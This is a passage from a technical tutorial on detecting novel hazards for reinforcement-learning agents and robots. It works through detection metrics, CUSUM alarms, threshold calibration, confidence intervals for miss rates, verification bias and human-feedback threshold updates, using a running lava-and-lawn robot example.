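CDT is strict because it combines false alarms and misses in a single number. If a detector had a 5% false alarm rate on each task and its alarms were independent, it would get through 20 normal tasks without an alarm only 36% of the time, so its CDT on such trials could not exceed 36% even if it caught every novelty. But a detector that ignored the game and always raised the alarm at the 41st task would have a CDT of 100%, because no trial has more than 40 normal tasks. Its average delay would be about 20 tasks if the number of normal tasks per trial were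 spread evenly, so CDT has to be read together with average delay.

The agents detect novelty by tracking how often they complete their tasks. One method compares the pass rates in two successive windows of tasks and signals novelty if they differ by more than a threshold. The other compares the pass rate in one window with the agent's known pass rate on normal tasks. Gamage and colleagues had 12 settings to choose from, with different window lengths and thresholds.

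According to the appendix, Gamage and colleagues ran the settings, kept the one with the highest CDT for each agent, and reported the results from that setting. They mention no separate trials for tuning, so they apparently chose the settings using the same novelties they scored the detectors on. Chance probably added little to the results, because each agent played 1,600 trials. The larger concern is that the chosen settings suit these eight novelties and might not suit a ninth. The researchers could have avoided this by choosing each setting on seven novelties and scoring it on the eighth, or by setting the threshold from sequences of normal tasks alone.

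Even with this advantage, the detectors did poorly. The two best agents had an average CDT of about 45%, while 47 human volunteers, who were not experienced players, reached 96%. The volunteers noticed the change after an average of 1.07 novel tasks, while the best agent needed about eight. An agent that always shoots straight at the pigs had a CDT of about 15%, lower than the 28% of an agent that shoots at random, because it almost never passed a task and its pass rate could hardly fall.

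The cut-off for the three non-random agents was 1.5 standard deviations from the normal pass rate, measured over ten tasks. For an agent that normally passes half its tasks, two or fewer passes out of ten would be beyond this cut-off, and this would happen by luck alone about 5.5% of the time. Over four separate ten-task windows, the chance of at least one such false alarm is about 20%.

A detector that monitors pass rates also cannot react until the agent has started to fail. That may be acceptable in Angry Birds, but a robot that must fail several times to detect lava would be destroyed first.

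### Disturbances that last

Early tests on agents changed the environment in simple ways. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021), in *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, altered physical parameters such as gravity or corrupted the agent's images. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that such benchmarks leave out disturbances that depend on their own earlier values. Their example is a smudge on a robot's camera, which causes the same error in successive readings. The earlier benchmarks added fresh random noise at every step or made one constant change.

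They generate lasting disturbances with an autoregressive process, in which the noise at each step is a multiple of earlier noise plus a new random part:

Y_t = φ · Y_(t−1) + ε_t.

With φ = 0.95, a high value tends to stay high for many steps. Nasvytis and colleagues use this noise in three kinds of test. In the simplest, the agent receives only the noise. In the second, the noise distorts the agent's observations but leaves the world unchanged. In the third, it changes the state of the world, so the same action leads to a different state. They report that the best existing detectors failed to identify such disturbances.

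Alice can see why with her temperature sensor. Suppose its errors are normally independent from step to step, with a standard deviation of 1. After a fault, the standard deviation is the same, but each error is 0.95 times the previous one plus some new noise. Each reading on its own is as ordinary as before, so a detector that judges one reading at a time and has a 1% false alarm rate will go off for only 1% of the faulty readings. But the fault raises the standard deviation of the average error over 20 consecutive readings from 0.22 to about 0.86, so an alarm on that average, with the same 1% false alarm rate, would go off about half the time.

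Nasvytis and colleagues' own detector, DEXTER, works on this principle. It computes many statistics of a stretch of observations, such as the number of peaks and the correlation between successive values, and looks for unusual combinations. It outperformed earlier detectors in their tests. They designed it to detect any anomaly, but its statistics include the correlations they had built into the benchmark, so its lead is partly due to the test.

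They also add up DEXTER's scores over time with the cumulative sum method (CUSUM), which RIQN uses as well. At each step, the running total g changes according to

g_t = max(0, g_(t−1) + e_t − ν − k),

where e is the new score, ν its normal average and k a small allowance. The alarm goes off when g passes a threshold. Suppose that normal scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, that k is 0.5 and that the threshold is 5. With independent scores, Alice would get about one false alarm in 900 normal steps. If a smudge then raised every score by 1, the alarm would go off after about ten steps. A threshold on single scores with the same false alarm rate would need about 50.

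Like the summed scores in Sentinel, this total can miss a single very unusual step. A lava cell with a score of 4 would add only 3.5 to the total, but the same score would pass the single-score threshold of about 3.1. Alice therefore needs both alarms, with the false alarm budget split between them.

### Changes that no single frame shows

If a robot's wheels start to slip on a lawn, its camera still shows an ordinary lawn. The change appears only in the results of the robot's actions, such as when it drives forward and ends up too far to the left. Nasvytis and colleagues call such changes in the environment's behaviour semantic anomalies, and changes that affect only the observations sensory anomalies. For images, "semantic" instead refers to a new kind of object.

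The human players in NovPhy had the same difficulty. They usually noticed a new object or a reversed slingshot in the first task, but took longer when the change became visible only after they had launched a bird. They most often missed a stronger upward current of air, in tasks where they had to adjust their aim only slightly.

A detector for such changes has to know which action the agent took. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compares eight detectors on a simulated lunar lander. One of them, PEDM, trains several networks to predict the next state from the current state and the action. Each network makes several random predictions, and the novelty score is the squared distance between the real next state and the closest prediction, so one accurate prediction is enough to make a transition look normal.

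Mittag and colleagues set PEDM's threshold to the highest score among held-out normal transitions. They did not use the test faults to set it, and they note that they did not tune it for speed or detection. But under this rule, the false alarm rate depends on the size of the calibration set. If the transitions are exchangeable, the expected rate is about 1% with 100 held-out transitions and about 0.01% with 10,000. Suppose scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centered at 0 for normal transitions and at 4 for a hazard. Going from 100 to 10,000 transitions then raises the typical threshold from about 2.3 to about 3.7 and lowers the detection rate from 95% to 61%. Because collecting more data makes the detector less sensitive, the threshold should be a quantile instead of the maximum.

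Several detectors in the benchmark identified corrupted observations and sudden changes of regime with high accuracy. They did much worse when observations arrived late or when the effect of an action changed. A delayed observation is a real one from a few steps earlier, so it looks normal on its own.

Mittag and colleagues compared scores from the same time step of clean and disturbed runs. This matters because normal scores can change a great deal during an episode. Zollicoffer and colleagues' scores, for example, tend to be highest in the first few steps, when the world model has almost no history. If a fault always began late in the episode, comparing its scores with all the normal scores would mix the effect of the fault with the effect of time.

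### Novelty that the agent's own actions bring about

In an image benchmark, the classifier's decisions do not change the detector's input, but an agent's reaction to a fault leads it to states that it might never have visited otherwise. Mittag and colleagues therefore use two procedures. They add sensor noise and similar disturbances to a recorded flight, which leaves an otherwise identical clean copy for comparison. For faults in actions or dynamics, they fly the lander again with the fault present, because a recording could not show where the agent would have ended up.

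The agent's habits also determine what counts as normal. Zollicoffer and colleagues trained an agent to go from the left of a small map, through a door, to a goal on the right. It had no reason to look back, so its world model was rarely trained on views of the door's far side. They then disabled the goal and counted as novel only the steps in which the agent interacted with it. The bound's accuracy was 49%, and many of its alarms seem to have come at the door, which had not changed. When they trained the agent from both sides of the map, the accuracy was 91%.

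They leave open whether an alarm at the back of the door is an error. For Alice, as with wet grass and dim light, the answer depends on whether the robot's trained behaviour is safe there. The door is harmless, but the robot has had little practice on that side.

Zollicoffer and colleagues found only a weak relation between the world model's surprise and how undecided the agent was about its next action. An agent can therefore be quite sure what to do in a situation that its world model failed to predict, so hesitation between actions is not a reliable sign of such situations.

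Robot monitors that take their thresholds from successful runs, such as the one for surgical robots described earlier, have a similar limitation. Failures don't influence the threshold, so the detection rates are valid for the failures in the test. But the calibration runs show only the robot's usual routes to success, and a new route that also works may set off the alarm. Retraining can also change the usual routes. If Alice gives her robot a new policy that crosses the lawn by another path, its normal scores will change even though the garden is the same, and she will have to reset the threshold using new episodes.

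## Reporting the result and revising the threshold after real cases

Alice now has a threshold and a list of detection rates, and somebody else has to decide whether her robots may work unsupervised. A single figure such as "97% detection" would not help that person much. Alice's report should give:

- the false alarm rate on fresh normal data, with its unit, its interval and the conditions under which she measured it
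- the detection rate for each proxy family at the one threshold she will use, with the number of independent trials
- the assumption under which those rates would also apply to a hazard
- the kinds of novelty that nobody tested.

If nine of 1,000 fresh normal trips raise an alarm, the observed false alarm rate is 0.9%, with an exact 95% interval of 0.4% to 1.7%. A true rate falls outside this interval only if the chance of nine or more alarms, or of nine or fewer, is below 2.5% at that rate.

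### When the detector catches every proxy

Suppose the detector catches tarmac in all 300 trials. The measured miss rate is zero, but a detector that missed 1% of tarmac would also have no misses in 300 trials about 5% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is 0.049. To find the 95% upper confidence limit on the miss rate m, Alice solves (1 − m)³⁰⁰ = 0.05 and gets 0.99%. The rule of three approximates this limit as 3/n after n trials without a miss, which gives about 10% for 30 trials and 0.1% for 3,000.

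The rule assumes independent trials, but 300 neighbouring cells from one car park may provide little more evidence than one. It also applies only to tarmac, so the miss rates for moss and lava remain unknown.

Adding more families helps only modestly. Suppose, generously, that hazards came from the same source as Alice's families, and that the detector passed on all five families she tried. By the same arithmetic, it could still fail on up to 45% of the families from that source. She would need about 300 families, not 300 trials, to bring that figure down to 1%.

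### A sample report

The numbers below are invented. In each trial, the robot makes a separate trip and drives up to one patch of the family. None of these families influenced the detector's design.

| Family | Caught | Detection rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors that contradict each other | 1 of 100 | 1% | 0–5% |
| Moss | 35 of 100 | 35% | 26–45% |
| Gravel path | 80 of 100 | 80% | 71–87% |
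| Frosted grass | 90 of 100 | 90% | 82–95% |
| Tarmac | 300 of 300 | 100% | 99–100% |

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Threshold | The tenth-highest of the top scores from 999 normal trips, fixed before any test |
| False alarms | 9 of 1,000 fresh normal trips, or 0.9% (0.4–1.7%) |
| Conditions | Trips of 200 steps in twelve gardens, in dry weather and daylight, with the current policy |
| Assumption | An unforeseen dangerous terrain scores at least as high as gravel. If so, the detector catches at least 71% of it. No data support this. |
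| Not tested | Terrain that differs mainly in temperature, terrain that moves, ground that looks normal but behaves differently under the wheels, anything at night |
| Known gap | The detector does no better on contradictory sensors than on an ordinary trip |

The 71% is the lower end of the interval for gravel. A reader who thinks some dangerous ground looks more like moss can use 26% instead.

Alice can fill in the "not tested" row without guessing at hazards. For each sensor reading, she checks whether at least one family changed it substantially. She does the same for the order of the readings and the results of the robot's actions. She has never thought of lava, but a reader who has worked near a volcano may think of it on seeing "temperature" in the row.

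### The first real cases

Suppose five robots meet lava during their first year of use. The detector stops three, and the other two burn. The observed detection rate is 60%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 15% to 95%. Alice would need about a hundred cases to know the rate to within ten percentage points.

Five cases can still test the assumption in her report. If the true rate were 71%, the detector would catch three or fewer out of five about 45% of the time, so this result doesn't contradict her. If it caught one or none, which would happen less than 3% of the time at that rate, she would have to withdraw the claim.

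The cases also show her what the hazard looks like, so she can add temperature to the score, test on heated plates, and measure a detection rate for lava as she did for the other families. The next hazard is still unknown, and the rate for lava is no better a guide to it than the rate for gravel was.

### Cases that never reach the record

Alice visits every hazard that raises an alarm, but a missed hazard enters her records only if it leaves visible damage, such as a burnt robot. A detection rate computed from those records will therefore usually be too high.

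Doctors call this problem verification bias. It arises because patients with a normal test result rarely get the definitive examination. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) relates it to selective labels, the machine-learning term for cases where an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone observes.

*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) works through an example with 500 patients. A scan looks abnormal in 100 of them, 75 of whom have a biopsy, and 50 turn out to have the disease. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, and five have the disease. Among the biopsied patients, the scan found 50 of 55 cases, or 91%. But if the disease is as common in patients without a biopsy as in biopsied patients with the same scan result, there would be about 67 cases among the 100 patients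 with abnormal scans and 50 among the 400 with normal ones. The corrected detection rate is 67 out of 117, or 57%.

The correction assumes that only the scan result influenced who had a biopsy. It also depends heavily on a few missed cases. If the 40 biopsies had found two cases instead of five, the corrected rate would be 77%. With one case it would be 87%, and with none it would be 100%. Cronin and Vickers also simulated screening studies of 5,000 patients in which a tenth had biopsies. The true AUROC was 0.75, but 95% of the corrected estimates fell between 0.58 and 0.86, about as wide a range as from a study of 100 fully examined patients.

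Alice can apply the same correction by inspecting a random sample of trips without an alarm. Suppose the robots made 10,000 trips, 9,900 of them without an alarm, and she reviews the video of 300 of those 9,900 and finds no hazard. By the rule of three, nearly 1% of the trips without an alarm, or about 97, could still contain a missed hazard. With three detections, the true detection rate could be as low as 3%. Random sampling removes the bias, but the sample has to be large when hazards are rare. She can use her time better by reviewing, say, one in five of the trips that scored just below the threshold and one in 50 of the rest. She then counts each miss from the first group as five and each miss from the second as 50.

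Alice must also judge alarms and silent trips by the same standard. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that using a better reference test for positive results than for negative ones makes a diagnostic test look more accurate than it is. Alice would make this mistake if she visited the site of every alarm but counted a silent trip as safe whenever the robot came home.

### Updating the threshold from labelled cases

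With enough labelled cases, one can set the threshold from the miss rate directly. Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024), in *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback*, describe a system for uses such as reading brain scans. (The "false positives" of the title are misses.) It starts by sending everything to a human expert and raises the threshold only as the evidence allows:

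1. If an input scores above the current threshold, an expert labels it. If it scores below, an expert labels it with probability p, which is 20% in the experiments.
2. For each candidate threshold, the system estimates the miss rate as the share of confirmed outliers that score below it. An outlier from the random checks counts 1/p times, or five times here, to make up for those that nobody checked.
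3. The system adds a safety margin, which shrinks as confirmed outliers accumulate.
4. It adopts the highest threshold at which the estimate plus the margin is at most α, the miss rate the user will accept.

Suppose α is 5% and experts have confirmed 2,000 outliers. A candidate threshold would miss 20 that an earlier, lower threshold flagged and five that random checks found. Each of the five counts five times, so the estimated miss rate is (20 + 5 × 5)/2,000, or 2.25%. With the constants from the experiments, the margin is 2.2%, which brings the total to 4.45%. This is below α, so the system can adopt the threshold. With 400 confirmed outliers in the same proportions, the margin would be 4.7% and the total 6.95%, so the candidate would fail.

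Vishwakarma and colleagues prove that, with a chosen probability, the true miss rate stays below α at all times. The proof assumes that inputs are independent draws from an unchanging mixture of normal data and outliers, and that very high or low scores are rare. The method does not guarantee a false alarm rate. If the score were useless, the system would keep misses at 5% by sending about 95% of normal inputs to the expert, who would have much more work.

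The experiments used a smaller margin than the proof requires, with constants chosen by simulation. With that margin, the system needed about 350 confirmed outliers before it could let any input pass without an alarm. Collecting them took 1,770 inputs when outliers made up 20% of the data and 14,167 when they made up 2.5%. With the original formula and 1,000 candidate thresholds, it would need roughly 17,000 outliers. If one trip in 10,000 met a hazard, Alice would need 3.5 million trips to collect 350 cases, with a person watching each trip.

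The guarantee also applies to outliers as a group rather than to each type. If 96% of them are snow and 4% are lava, a detector that misses all the lava can still have a miss rate below 5%. When the mixture changes, the estimated miss rate reflects mostly the old outliers for a while, so Vishwakarma and colleagues suggest using only recent cases and, after detecting a change, sending every case to the expert again.

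*ASAT* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025) also retrains the score on the confirmed outliers. When the method started from the energy score, retraining let over 40% more normal images pass without an alarm while misses stayed below 5%. But when the outliers changed to a kind harder to distinguish from normal data, misses temporarily exceeded the limit. In one such test the excess was larger than with a fixed score, because the new score had become specialised to the earlier outliers. The formal guarantee covers a more cautious version of the method than the one tested, and both versions assume that the experts make no mistakes.

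*CHILD* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that takes far less of the experts' time. A physician reviews at most 5% of the images, chosen from those that score just on the familiar side of an estimated boundary. The system then adjusts later scores according to how closely each image resembles the reviewed ones. With benchmark labels standing in for the physicians, this lowered the average FPR95 on four medical collections from 72.6% to 60.3%, so the detector still missed most outliers. Reviewing random images instead lowered it to 62.5%, which is most of the same gain. Random review also gives an unbiased estimate of the miss rate, which review near the boundary alone cannot.

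### Updates that trust the detector's own alarms

Other methods learn from alarms without anyone checking whether they were correct. *Model-free Test Time Adaptation for Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) motivates its method with an example in which normal data are centred on 0 and outliers on 2. A threshold of 1.96 catches about half of the outliers. One can use the flagged outliers to estimate where the rest lie and lower the threshold to 1.35, which catches 90% but raises the false alarm rate by four percentage points. This works because the outliers the detector misses are of the same kind as those it catches. If it caught only snow, the flagged cases would provide no information about a different novelty such as lava.

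Ejilemele and Mendez-Mendez update their threshold after each newly detected class by averaging in the value that would have worked best for that class, so classes the system never detects don't affect the threshold. In one test with handwritten digits, the threshold after seven known digits was 1.36 standard deviations, while the best value for the next digit was 0.59. The system caught 39% of the new digit's images, compared with the 66% it would have caught at the best value.

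Unchecked updates can also make a working detector worse. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Balachandran, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, studied detectors that store the inputs they flag and use them as examples of novelty. When real outliers were rare and came in bursts, over 90% of the stored "outliers" were normal inputs, and the AUROC fell by 0.16 on average. A fixed threshold gave 19.4% false alarms instead of the intended 10%, because the normal data had changed since training. Balachandran also proves that unlabelled data can look identical whether normal conditions have changed or outliers that resemble unusual normal inputs have arrived. If 5% of inputs are such outliers, a method that keeps false alarms at 10% in both cases can catch at most 69% of them unless someone inspects the inputs.

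### Protections that work without an alarm

Suppose one trip in 2,000 meets a hazard. If Alice doesn't know her detector's miss rate, she can promise only that she will lose at most one robot in 2,000 trips, the same as without a detector. If she adds a second protection that fails one time in 100, independently of the detector, the limit becomes one in 200,000 even if the detector misses every hazard. She should therefore not rely on the threshold alone.

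One such protection is to plan cautiously where the reward is uncertain, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' inverse reward design. This needs no threshold, but it still depends on the sensors. If lava gives the same readings as grass, the planner and the detector will fail together, so Alice can't multiply their failure rates to estimate how often both fail.

Other protections don't use the terrain sensors. Alice can keep the robot on ground that a person has surveyed, require approval before it enters a new area, or have it send a cheap probe ahead. These protections also rely on assumptions, which belong in her report next to the one about gravel. A boundary around surveyed ground, for example, protects the robot only as long as nothing dangerous moves into the area.
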